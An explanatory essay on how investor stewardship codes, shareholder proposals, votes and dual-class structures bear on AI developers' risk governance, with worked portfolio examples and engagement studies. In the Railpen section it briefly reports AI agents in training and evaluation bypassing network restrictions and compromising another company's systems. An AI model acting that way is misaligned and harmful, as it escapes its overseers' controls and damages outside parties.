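# Investor stewardship codes as a way to influence AI companies' risk governance

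## Stewardship codes and the means shareholders have to press a company

Stewardship is what an investor does, beyond buying and selling, to oversee the companies it owns on behalf of its clients and beneficiaries. A stewardship code is a published set of principles for how institutional investors, such as pension funds, insurers and fund managers, should do this work and report on it. The best known is the UK Stewardship Code, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator of audit and company reporting, first published in 2010. The Code covers ownership in general and does not mention any specific technology. People became interested in applying it to AI developers (companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models) because several of the largest are listed companies and ordinary pension funds hold their shares.

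### The chain from saver to company

When a nurse pays into a workplace pension, the pension fund is the asset owner. Its trustees owe duties to the nurse but seldom pick shares themselves. They pay an asset manager, which might buy shares in Microsoft and a few thousand other companies. The manager usually also meets the companies and votes the shares, often after reading advice from a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote at company meetings. The trustees see what the manager chooses to tell them about this work, and the nurse sees almost none of it.

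A stewardship code applies to the middle of the chain. The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026*, the current edition, sets out six principles for owners and managers. One covers how an owner selects and oversees its managers. Another covers engagement, which means writing to or meeting with a company to try to change what it does or discloses. A third covers the use of votes and other rights. The remaining three cover investment decisions, market-wide risks and the monitoring of service providers. Proxy advisers, investment consultants and firms that engage on behalf of others have a separate, shorter set of principles. The nurse and Microsoft, at the two ends of the chain, don't sign the Code and have no obligations under it.

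### Four editions of the UK Code

The Institutional Shareholders Committee, an investor body, published a statement of principles in 2002 and turned it into a code in 2009, according to the FRC's 2012 edition of the Code. Sir David Walker, who reviewed the governance of banks after the financial crisis, then recommended that a regulator take charge of it. The FRC agreed to do so in December 2009 at the government's request, according to its *Implementation of the UK Stewardship Code* (2010), and published the first official edition in July 2010.

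The first UK Stewardship Code had seven principles, which applied on a "comply or explain" basis, meaning that a signatory either followed each one or gave its reasons for not doing so. Under the principles, investors had to publish policies on stewardship, conflicts of interest and voting, monitor their companies, set guidelines for escalating from private engagement to stronger steps, act with other investors where appropriate, and report periodically. The 2012 edition made only minor changes. According to the pensions consultancy LCP, an investor could join just by publishing a statement of commitment. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) began grading those statements only in 2016.

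The FRC's grading of signatories went badly. In 2018 the government asked Sir John Kingman to review the FRC as a whole, which led to BEIS's *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018), usually called the Kingman Review. Kingman called the Code "a major and well-intentioned intervention" that was "not effective in practice". The FRC had started with three tiers and put only 40 signatories in the top one. Two years later, 200 of the 278 signatories were in the top tier, because more of them had lengthened their policy statements. The FRC was checking what investors wrote about their intentions and knew little about what they did. Kingman recommended a fundamental shift towards outcomes and effectiveness, and said the government should seriously consider abolishing the Code if it remained "simply a driver of boilerplate reporting".

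The FRC responded with the 2020 edition, published in October 2019. It had twelve principles for owners and managers and six for service providers, and it replaced "comply or explain" with "apply and explain", so signatories could no longer opt out of a principle by giving a reason. According to the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code* (2023), applicants had to report how they had applied the principles over the previous twelve months, and had to report again every year to stay on the list. This met part of Kingman's complaint, because the FRC now read accounts of actual engagements, though investors still wrote those accounts themselves.

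The 2026 edition, published in June 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, cuts the twelve principles to six and aims to reduce paperwork. The FRC (2025) expected reports to become 20–30% shorter. The new edition merges the separate principles on engagement, collaboration and escalation into one. Some investors worried that companies and managers would take this to mean that collaboration and escalation now mattered less. The FRC's *Feedback statement* (2025) says that both remain important tools and that signatories should keep reporting on them, though not every signatory will have reason to escalate in a given year. The law firm Linklaters expected both companies and investors to find this clarification helpful.

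### What the change of definition does

Both editions define stewardship as "the responsible allocation, management and oversight of capital". In 2020 its purpose was to create "long-term value" for the people whose money is invested, and the definition ended by describing lasting benefits to society, the economy and the environment as a result. The 2026 edition changes "long-term value" to "long-term sustainable value" and removes those wider benefits from the definition. The economy, the environment and society now appear in a supporting paragraph, under which investors take account of long-term risks and opportunities "having regard to" all three, "upon which beneficiaries' interests depend".

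The FRC said it replaced the 2020 sentence because some people had read it as a set of standalone objectives that every signatory must show it had delivered, whereas the FRC wanted each signatory to set its own. The new wording resembles section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, which sets out what British directors must consider while they pursue the success of the company. PRI's *Policy briefing*, from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, stressed that the supporting text still covers sustainability risks. Portfolio Adviser's *FRC updates Stewardship Code and adopts amended definition* reported concern among some in the industry that the new edition is a step down from the old.

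The difference matters more for AI than it would for executive pay. If a model helps someone make a weapon, or an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the developer. The 2020 wording let a manager cite benefits for society as part of what stewardship leads to, but under the 2026 wording the manager also has to connect the harm to its own clients, either because the developer will face lawsuits or regulation or because the damage will reach clients through their other investments or their own lives. Managers can often make that connection, and the phrase about beneficiaries' interests seems to invite it. But a manager who would rather not raise the subject can now justify silence more easily, although the 2020 wording never obliged anyone to raise it either.

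### What the Code binds anyone to

Joining is voluntary. A signatory sends the FRC a yearly report on its activities and their outcomes, and every four years a disclosure on its governance, resources, policies and conflicts of interest. Its governing body must approve both. The FRC compares the yearly report with short prompts under each principle and, if it is satisfied with the quality, keeps the organisation on a public list. The only penalty is removal from the list, and the FRC has suspended this for existing signatories during 2026, its transition year. Still, being listed has some commercial value. In June 2025 the list had nearly 300 signatories, with around £50 trillion under management, and several asked the FRC for transitional arrangements because their status was commercially sensitive.

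The FRC judges an investor's report, not whether the investor pressed the right company on the right subject. Its chief executive, Richard Moriarty, has stressed that the Code "does not direct how any signatory should choose to invest". A manager whose meetings with an AI developer changed nothing can describe them candidly and remain a signatory. The developer has no duty to attend such meetings. Researchers have studied, outside AI, whether any edition of the Code has changed what investors do.

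Most of the large AI developers are American, and the United States has no official stewardship code. The nearest counterpart is the Framework for U.S. Stewardship and Governance, launched in 2017 by the Investor Stewardship Group, a group of large investors. No regulator assesses how its signatories apply it. Signatories to the British code also own American shares, though, and their reports to the FRC cover their stewardship of those shares.

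### The means of pressure, and the American rules that limit them

Investors usually start with a letter or a meeting, which takes little effort and lets a company change its plans without public embarrassment. If that fails, they can publish the letter or gather co-signatories. A letter alone works only if the company has some reason to respond. SpaceX, the rocket company that merged with Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, received several such letters before it sold shares to the public in June. The Californian pension fund CalPERS and New York officials wrote first, working from press accounts of the planned terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the prospectus, when it appeared, contained every provision they had objected to. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of asset owners whose members hold about $5.2 trillion, followed on 9 June with a long letter,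 *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), which asked for a single class of shares and a meeting.

Companies often listen to a shareholder because of its votes, but an American rule limits how large shareholders can use them to apply pressure. A holder of more than 5% of a listed company must report its stake to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Holders who do not seek to influence control may use a short form, Schedule 13G, while the others must file the longer Schedule 13D and update it more often. In February 2025, SEC staff issued new guidance on who may use the short form. A large holder may still explain its views and how they inform its votes. If it pressures management, for example by stating or implying that it will vote against directors unless the company adopts its recommendation, it may lose the short form. BlackRock and Vanguard,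 two of the largest asset managers in the world, briefly paused their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could say. The guidance does not affect holders of 5% or less, but it makes it harder for the shareholders with the most votes to threaten to use them.

The next step is a shareholder proposal, a resolution that a shareholder writes and the company puts to a vote at its annual meeting. In the United States most proposals are advisory, so a board may ignore even one that wins a majority. They put pressure on boards through publicity and because it is awkward for a board to defy its own shareholders. Since the 1940s an SEC rule, now Rule 14a-8, has required companies to print qualifying proposals in the proxy materials, the documents that go to all shareholders before the meeting. Holding $2,000 of stock for three years is enough to meet the ownership requirement, so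 a church or a small fund can put a question about AI safety to every shareholder of Alphabet at almost no cost.

Companies may leave a shareholder proposal out of the proxy statement on certain grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business. For decades they asked SEC staff first, and the staff's reply served as an inexpensive ruling for both sides. In November 2025 the staff announced that for the 2026 season it would stop giving its view on most of these requests, except those about what state law permits. A company still had to tell the SEC and the proponent that it meant to exclude a proposal, but it could now decide largely for itself. A proponent who disagreed had to go to court.

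On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot. The SEC's two-page fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the commission's statutory authority, that many of its original justifications have not held up, and that it has stunted the growth of state law. A companion change would give companies more freedom to vote the proxies they hold on proposals that shareholders raise at the meeting but that are not in the printed materials, although shareholders could opt out for their own shares. The law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) describes both changes as part of a wider rewrite of the proxy rules.

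As far as public records show, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) was still a proposal in early December 2026. Its 60-day comment period could not have closed before mid-November. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, Trillium Asset Management and the Presbyterian Church, all of them involved in filing shareholder proposals, sent some of the first comments. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that experts expect litigation that could pause a final rule, and that others in the market fear a "race to bottom" between states.

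SpaceX is an early example of how state law may let companies restrict shareholder proposals. The company is incorporated in Texas, and its bylaws adopt a Texas provision that requires a shareholder to hold at least 3% of the voting shares for six months, and to solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power, before submitting a proposal. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion, so no church or small fund will meet the requirement.

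Voting against a director is a stronger step than an advisory vote because it concerns the director's seat, but it does not always remove the director. Under plurality voting, an unopposed candidate needs only one vote in favour to win, though many large American companies now expect a director who fails to win a majority to offer to resign. Shareholders can target a specific director, such as the chair of the committee that oversees risk. The Council of Institutional Investors keeps a public list of directors who approved unequal voting rights before a company went public, so that its members can consider voting against them at other companies.

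Shareholders can bring two main kinds of lawsuit. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf for breach of duty. In a securities class action, investors sue together over false or misleading statements, which could include statements about safety testing. SpaceX has restricted both by requiring a 3% stake for a derivative suit and adopting bylaws that bar class actions and send disputes to the Texas Business Court or to arbitration. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes these rules as untested, and the lawyers it quotes are certain that someone will challenge them in court.

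The last option is to sell the shares. An investor that sells gives up its votes and its meetings with the company, and in a liquid market somebody else buys the shares the same day. Threatening to sell can influence a company more than selling does, particularly when the company is about to raise money. Index funds cannot credibly make this threat because they have to hold whatever the index holds.

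### Who holds the votes at AI developers

Steps that rely on a shareholder vote depend on outside shareholders being able to win it, or at least come close, and at several AI developers they cannot. Dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others, give Alphabet's founders 52.9% of the votes and Meta's 60.8%. A proposal that Alphabet's founders opposed would fail with 47.1% of the votes even if every other shareholder backed it.

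For this reason investors often look at independent support, the share of votes in favour among shareholders other than founders and insiders. If founders hold a fraction *c* of the votes and cast them all against, and everyone else votes, a proposal with overall support *F* has independent support of *F* / (1 − *c*). Overall support of 10% would then correspond to independent support of about 21% at Alphabet and about 26% at Meta. If half of the votes held by Alphabet's outside shareholders favoured a proposal, its overall support would still be under 24%.

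Dual-class share structures have become more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, which helps to explain why investors who object to the structure still buy the shares.

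Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, has five classes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out their rights:

- Class A is the stock on sale to the public, with one vote per share.
- Class F is a single share, which a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and no economic rights.
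- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees. It generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- Class N has no votes except where the law requires them. Its holders are mainly business partners, Amazon and Google among them.
- Class E goes to employees other than the founders, who may vote it only on certain limited matters.

Class A holders therefore split 49.9% of the vote however many shares exist, and the prospectus warns them that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". They could gain influence in two ways. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share follows the split among Class A holders. That share also disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust has no end date. In October it had one vacancy and four trustees, including the chair,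 Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described it as set to become the most valuable company of that type. Delaware law lets stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce the balancing duty if together they hold at least 2% of the stock or $2 million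 worth, whichever is less. This right may be more useful than the vote to an investor worried about harm to outsiders.

Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Each Class B share has ten votes, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board as a separate class, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the offering, by the Council of Institutional Investors' reading of a later amendment. Only Class B holders can remove him, and he controls that class. The class keeps its right to elect directors as long as one Class B share exists. The council had asked for the extra votes to expire within seven years, but the prospectus set no date. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026), an essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that control would presumably pass to Musk's heirs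 or to the managers of the trusts that hold the shares, whom the prospectus does not name.

Microsoft and Amazon each have one class of common stock with one vote per share, and no founder holds a majority, so a broad enough group of institutions could pass a proposal or vote out a director. Shareholders have limited influence over other AI developers through these companies. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is in non-voting Class N stock, so even if shareholders persuade Amazon's board, Amazon can press Anthropic as a large customer and supplier but cannot vote its shares.

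In October 2025 OpenAI, still a private company, reorganised as a public benefit corporation. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors and then held about 26% of the equity, while Microsoft held about 27%. Rule 14a-8 does not apply to companies that have not registered their shares with the SEC. Until OpenAI registers its shares, a pension fund that wants to press it can only do so through Microsoft or by writing to OpenAI directly.

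## Proposals to press AI developers through their shareholders, and the arguments about them

The UK Code lets signatories choose which subjects to raise with companies, so investors worried about AI have written their own requests. Most of these apply to every company that uses AI, including banks and retailers, with higher expectations for the companies that build it.

### What investors ask for

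Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, set out its expectations of companies on AI in 2023. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from the American shareholder-advocacy group Majority Action, reproduces the main passages. NBIM holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. It expects companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems and how those systems "align with human values and intent". Companies should also evaluate what happens if a system fails, keep humans in effective control, and have outsiders regularly verify and audit their systems. NBIM expects additional controls on systems that can pose "particularly severe risks to people, society or business outcomes".

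NBIM's guidance on additional controls applies in principle to the most advanced models, but it doesn't specify what those controls are or when a company should hold a model back. Two developers could both claim to comply even if one tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen and the other tests only for biased hiring advice.

Legal & General's asset management arm (L&G), a large British manager, published a more practical list of expectations in October 2023. L&G said a company should name a board member or committee responsible for AI, educate the board on AI risks at least once a year and tell customers when it is using AI. The company should assess product safety, identify its high-risk systems and describe what it is doing about them. Companies exposed to high-risk systems should "consider" outside assessments, which is weaker than NBIM's wording. L&G doesn't single out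 advanced models, so a developer would have to decide for itself whether they count as "high-risk".

Railpen, which manages over £34 billion for the pensions of British railway workers, says in its voting policy that it will consider voting against the responsible director where there is evidence of both "egregious social impact" from AI and inadequate governance. The harms it lists are discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations, emissions and job losses. Public pension funds in San Francisco and Vermont have similar clauses, but they consider voting against a director only after poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. All three funds wait for harm before they act, which may work for a recurring problem such as discrimination but is a poor way to deal with a rare and very large accident.

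Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance*, written with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability, gives investors a framework for questioning companies about governance, strategy, risk management and performance reporting. It covers developers as well as companies that only deploy AI. Its authors concentrate on short- and medium-term risks because they regard the long-term ones as "virtually unknown", though Railpen commits to monitoring them. They also concede that stewardship staff will rarely be AI experts. Events have since moved quickly. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

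Some investors work together. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, whose leaders include the managers Amundi and Fidelity International, has engaged the largest technology companies since 2022. Since 2024 it has asked them to adopt and publish four things:

1. ethical principles to guide how the company develops, buys or uses AI
2. strong governance and oversight of AI across its value chain
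3. an account of how it applies the principles through specific tools and programmes, down to individual products
4. impact assessments for AI, with an emphasis on human rights and high-risk uses

In a human rights impact assessment, a company works out whom its product might harm and what to do about it. A developer could include catastrophic misuse, but investors have mostly requested these assessments to address more immediate problems. *Shaping the future of ethical AI*, by Sarasin, a lead investor in the engagement with Alphabet, describes calls for more systematic assessments and for stronger oversight of content moderation on YouTube.

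Majority Action reports that the asset manager Federated Hermes, in its strategy for small and mid-sized companies, focuses its AI engagement on application software firms, which build products for other businesses and consumers. The manager reasons that these firms shape the safeguards that reach users, and smaller companies also give investors better access to management. This engagement is more relevant to how companies use AI models than to how developers train them.

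### Two broader proposals

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), published in April, is more a report for investors than a list of demands on companies. The initiative held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries and conducted 60 interviews. Participants, most of whom worked on stewardship of listed shares, discussed which real-world aims and specific actions investors could pursue and what support they would need. According to the initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025), the finance workstream behind the report studies how AI could cause parts of the financial system to fail and how finance could reduce AI risks, for instance by shaping incentives. This remit is broad enough to include severe risks, but a company that wanted to know what its shareholders expect would still have to consult documents like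 NBIM's.

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, would use the price of capital to influence developers. They want AI companies to disclose standardised information so that insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors can tell careful companies from careless ones. They describe an investor's decision with a formula for risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

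The value of a company to an investor can be written as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected financial return, σ(X) is how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose two AI companies each offer an expected return of £10 million, with a σ of £4 million at one and £8 million at the other. An investor with λ = 0.5 values them at £8 million and £6 million. If nobody can tell which company is which, both raise money on the same terms, and the more cautious company gets no funding advantage.

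Moreira Tomei and colleagues list disclosure topics that include privacy, energy, computing power, adversarial testing (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and interpretability (studying what happens inside it). The last two bear on severe risks more directly than most of what the pension funds ask for. The weakness is that E(X) counts only the investor's own returns, so it leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it, as the researchers acknowledge. They also think investors underestimate risk during a boom, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

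A shareholder request focused on severe risks might resemble the one Rosenbacke and colleagues address to both funders and developers. They ask every developer to state publicly who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A proper answer includes a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. A laboratory could publish all this without slowing down or revealing anything about its models' capabilities, and a pension fund could make the request in a two-page letter.

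### Why a diversified fund might want a costly safety measure

Most of these documents rely on the idea of a universal owner, an investor that holds shares across nearly the whole market and so bears the harm one company does to others. Railpen describes itself as one. A stewardship director at Federated Hermes used the idea on the podcast *The Responsibility of Investing* to explain why long-term investors should care about AI. Katelouzou (2025) criticises the older view that stewardship exists only to fix governance failures at individual companies.

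Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, put the argument in financial terms in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022). Owning many companies protects a fund from trouble at any one of them, but not from something that damages the whole economy, such as a financial crisis or climate change. Gordon concluded that diversified funds should use their stewardship to reduce such risks, because doing so improves their returns for the risk taken. Madison Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) applied similar reasoning to oil companies. It compared what a large investor would lose on its oil shares if the companies cut emissions with the climate damage it would avoid in the rest of its portfolio.

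In an invented example of how this would work with AI, a fund of £100 billion holds £2 billion of an AI developer and £98 billion of other companies. A safety measure, perhaps a longer period of testing before release, would cut the developer's value by 5% but spare the other companies damage worth 0.2% of their value. A founder whose whole fortune is in the developer would lose 5% of it, while the fund would gain overall. In the second column, the measure also delays useful AI products, which costs the other companies productivity gains worth 0.15% of their value.

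| | Safety measure alone | With productivity gains delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the developer | −£100m | −£100m |
| Damage avoided elsewhere | +£196m | +£196m |
| Productivity gains lost elsewhere | none | −£147m |
| Result for the fund | +£96m | −£51m |

In general, if the developer makes up a fraction *w* of the fund and loses a fraction *L* of its value, the fund gains only if the net benefit to its other holdings, as a fraction of their value, exceeds *Lw* / (1 − *w*). In the example, that threshold is about 0.1%. The net benefit is 0.2% in the first column and 0.05% in the second.

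AI differs most from oil in the second column. Cutting emissions mainly costs the companies that produce or burn fuel, whereas delaying an AI model could cost almost every company that hoped to use it. Many investors would estimate that cost to be high. Majority Action cites a Nuveen survey of 800 institutional investors in which 75% expected AI to bring a "profound increase in economic productivity" over the next decade.

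The answer also depends on the developer's share of the fund. If it were 6% instead of 2%, the fund would lose £300 million on the developer and gain only £188 million elsewhere, even with no productivity cost. So as AI companies make up more of the stock market, a universal owner's interests move closer to theirs.

The 0.2% is the hardest number to defend. It might represent a 1-in-50 chance of a 10% fall in the market, or a 1-in-500 chance of losing everything. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to distinguish 0.2% from 0.05%, whereas anyone can look up the developer's share price. The calculation also ignores harm that doesn't affect share prices, including most of what the fund's own members would suffer in a disaster.

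### Who pays for the stewardship

Even if the fund gained £96 million, the asset manager it has probably hired to deal with the developer would earn little from that gain. At a fee of 0.1% of assets, the manager would receive an extra £96,000 a year, which might pay for one employee. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst made this argument about index funds in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019). They added that rival managers tracking the same index get the same gain without spending anything, and that managers have business reasons to stay on good terms with companies, which choose who runs their employees' retirement plans.

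A larger manager has a slightly stronger incentive. One with £5 trillion invested in the same way would earn an extra £4.8 million a year. But if its own effort has a 1% chance of making the difference, the expected reward is £48,000 a year.

The pension fund is in a better position because it keeps nearly all of the gain. A 1% chance of £96 million is worth £960,000, enough to pay for a small team. The fund can hire its own staff, share the cost through a coalition, or write what it wants into its contract with the manager and pay for it. The last option is under discussion in Britain. The pensions magazine IPE read a paper by the Investment Association, which represents British asset managers, as implying that asset owners need to state their expectations better and build them into mandates. Bebchuk and Hirst's objection therefore seems strong against relying on index managers but much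 weaker against relying on large asset owners. Small pension schemes would still have a strong incentive to let others pay.

### Whether one company should bear the cost

Roberto Tallarita examined the same reasoning about climate change in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) and doubted that it would often lead investors to impose real costs on a company. One reason is that a portfolio includes only some of the companies that contribute to the problem. A fund can press the listed developers it owns, but OpenAI is still private. If a Chinese laboratory takes the business that a more cautious American one gives up, the fund bears the cost and gets little of the benefit.

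Another reason is that a large manager runs many funds with different interests. If a £10 billion technology fund had 30% of its money in the developer, the safety measure from the example would cost it £150 million on that holding and save it £14 million elsewhere. The manager owes duties to the clients of both its global fund and its technology fund, but pressing for the measure would help the first group at the expense of the second.

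Directors owe legal duties to their own company and to its shareholders as holders of that company's shares, so a board that openly accepted a 5% loss to protect its shareholders' other investments would risk a lawsuit. *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* (2026), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says investors cannot pursue sustainability goals at the expense of returns without a clear mandate from the client.

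The usual reply is that safety and profit conflict less often than the example assumes. A serious accident would bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and courts give directors wide discretion to decide that avoiding these is good for the company. Anthropic's directors must already weigh other people's interests because it is a public benefit corporation. For investors, *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change* (2026), a report from a series of workshops, concluded that fiduciary duty cannot justify every climate action, but that some support for climate action is consistent with the duties of long-term owners. A fund could probably defend pressing for better AI safety in the same way.

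An argument based on market-wide risk would first need to show that the risk spreads beyond one company. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) distinguishes risks to one company from risks to whole markets, and cautions that not every AI problem becomes a risk to whole markets. For example, a flawed hiring tool mostly hurts the company that uses it, while a model that lets amateurs hack into banks is a problem for everyone who owns bank shares.

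This reply defends less demanding requests, such as outside audits and named decision-makers, better than it defends a request for a long delay that rivals would exploit. To secure such a delay, investors may do better to ask governments for rules that bind every developer. Railpen encourages investors to consider such advocacy. So far they have done little of it internationally, and PRI noted that investors' views were largely absent from the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

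### Companies with a founder in control

In *The False Hope of Stewardship in the Context of Controlling Shareholders* (2024), Dan Puchniak called stewardship codes a legal misfit in countries where most listed companies have a controlling family, founder or state. Many of these countries have copied the British code, which developed in a market where institutions together own most of a typical company's shares and no single holder dominates. That code was meant to get passive institutions to use the power they already had. Where one shareholder has control, institutions still lose every contested vote however active they are, even if they are willing to pay for stewardship and the law allows them to act.

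The code's assumptions often don't fit AI developers, though they normally fit companies in Britain and the United States. Founders hold the majority of votes at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon are the large exceptions.

Minority shareholders have some influence. They can embarrass a company in public, sue in some circumstances, or decline to buy new shares, which matters because AI developers need a great deal of money. They may also persuade the founder. Singapore has stewardship principles for family businesses, written for the controlling family instead of outside investors, and someone could write the equivalent for founders of AI companies. All of this depends on the founder's goodwill or need for capital, so Puchniak's objection still applies to any request a founder is determined to refuse.

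### Shareholders who want speed

Shareholders with more influence might use it to make developers go faster, although everything so far assumes they would use it for safety. An interviewee in Sustainable Investor thought institutions were far more likely to engage companies on adopting AI than on governing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that capital "more often prices the speed" than the risk, and that investors who have financed years of computing capacity will not let developers slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), warning that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

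Anthropic provided a small test soon after its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei called a delay of that length "very substantial". The company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, and cited no comment from any shareholder.

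The 7% rise is weak evidence against the worry that shareholders would punish a delay. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) described a fall of about 10% on the second day of trading, so the price was already moving this much. The essay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, and shareholders may have liked that proposal better than the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of over a month to a new base model. If that was the same delay, investors knew about much of it when they bought.

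The delay was also shorter than advocates of a substantial slowdown want. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Nobody has seen how shareholders would react to a slowdown that long, or to a six-week delay during which a competitor took Anthropic's customers.

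Anthropic's shareholders could not have voted the delay down, because the founders control the general vote. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, noted that this structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. Founder control therefore weakens both the institutional investors Puchniak discusses and impatient shareholders, and safety depends on what the founders want. Mowshowitz was less hopeful, reading the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, from a company that says it would otherwise lose to its rivals. The research firm Intropic, cited by Reuters, estimated that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. Because these funds also hold the rest of the market, they have about as strong a portfolio-wide interest in safety as any investor, but they could not outvote the founders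 if the founders chose speed.

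## What studies of shareholder engagement have found

Investors have pressed companies on pay, pollution and working conditions for decades, so most of the evidence on engagement comes from outside AI. Researchers can rarely tell what a company would have done if investors had left it alone.

### An experiment with 300 letters

In *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) chose at random which companies received a request. They worked with an index provider, a firm that compiles the lists of shares that index funds follow. Under the rules of its climate indices, a company without a science-based target (an emissions target in line with the Paris Agreement) would gradually lose its weight in them and drop out by March 2025. It could delay this until 2030 by sending a letter of commitment to the Science Based Targets initiative, a non-profit that checks such targets and keeps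 a public register.

The provider had the capacity to write to 300 companies, which Heeb and Kölbel drew at random, country by country, from 1,227 index members that had made no commitment. They left out 63 companies that a large investor coalition, Climate Action 100+, was already pressing. In early 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to the chair of each company's board, explained the rule and asked the company to commit by the end of the year. The other 927 companies faced the same rule but received no letter. A year later the researchers looked up all 1,227 in the public register, so neither the provider nor the companies assessed the result.

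By then, 21.0% of the companies that received a letter had committed, compared with 15.7% of the rest. That is about 16 extra companies, or one for every 19 letters. If the letters had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The best estimate is that a letter raised a company's chance of committing by a third, but the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 64%.

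A commitment requires little of a company at first, and getting a target verified is harder. After a year, the letters had not yet increased the share of companies with a target verified by the initiative, which was 4.0% among those that received a letter and 4.5% among the others. Verification often takes longer than a year, though, and *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024), a working paper since updated, followed the companies for longer. Within two years, the gap in commitments or targets was 6.4 percentage points. After four years, the letters had lowered reported emissions by about 18%.

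The 18% reduction is surprisingly large. If it is an average over all 300 companies, the ones that committed because of the letter cannot explain all of it. They made up about 6% of the group, so even if they had stopped emitting, the average would have fallen by only about 6%. Companies that would have committed anyway may have taken their targets more seriously after a letter to the chair, or the estimate may be partly due to chance. The result on commitments is safer to rely on.

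The index provider owned no shares in these companies and had no votes, which makes the experiment relevant to founder-controlled AI developers. Index funds cannot credibly threaten to sell a developer's shares, but the firm that writes the index can threaten to remove the developer. It could, for example, drop developers that don't let outsiders audit their safety testing. Somebody would have to define an adequate audit and keep a register that investors trusted, and the developers would have to care about being in the index. Heeb and Kölbel put the amount in exchange-traded funds that directly tracked the provider's climate indices at just over $100 million. Institutions with several trillion dollars had licensed the indices, but the companies could not know how much money would move.

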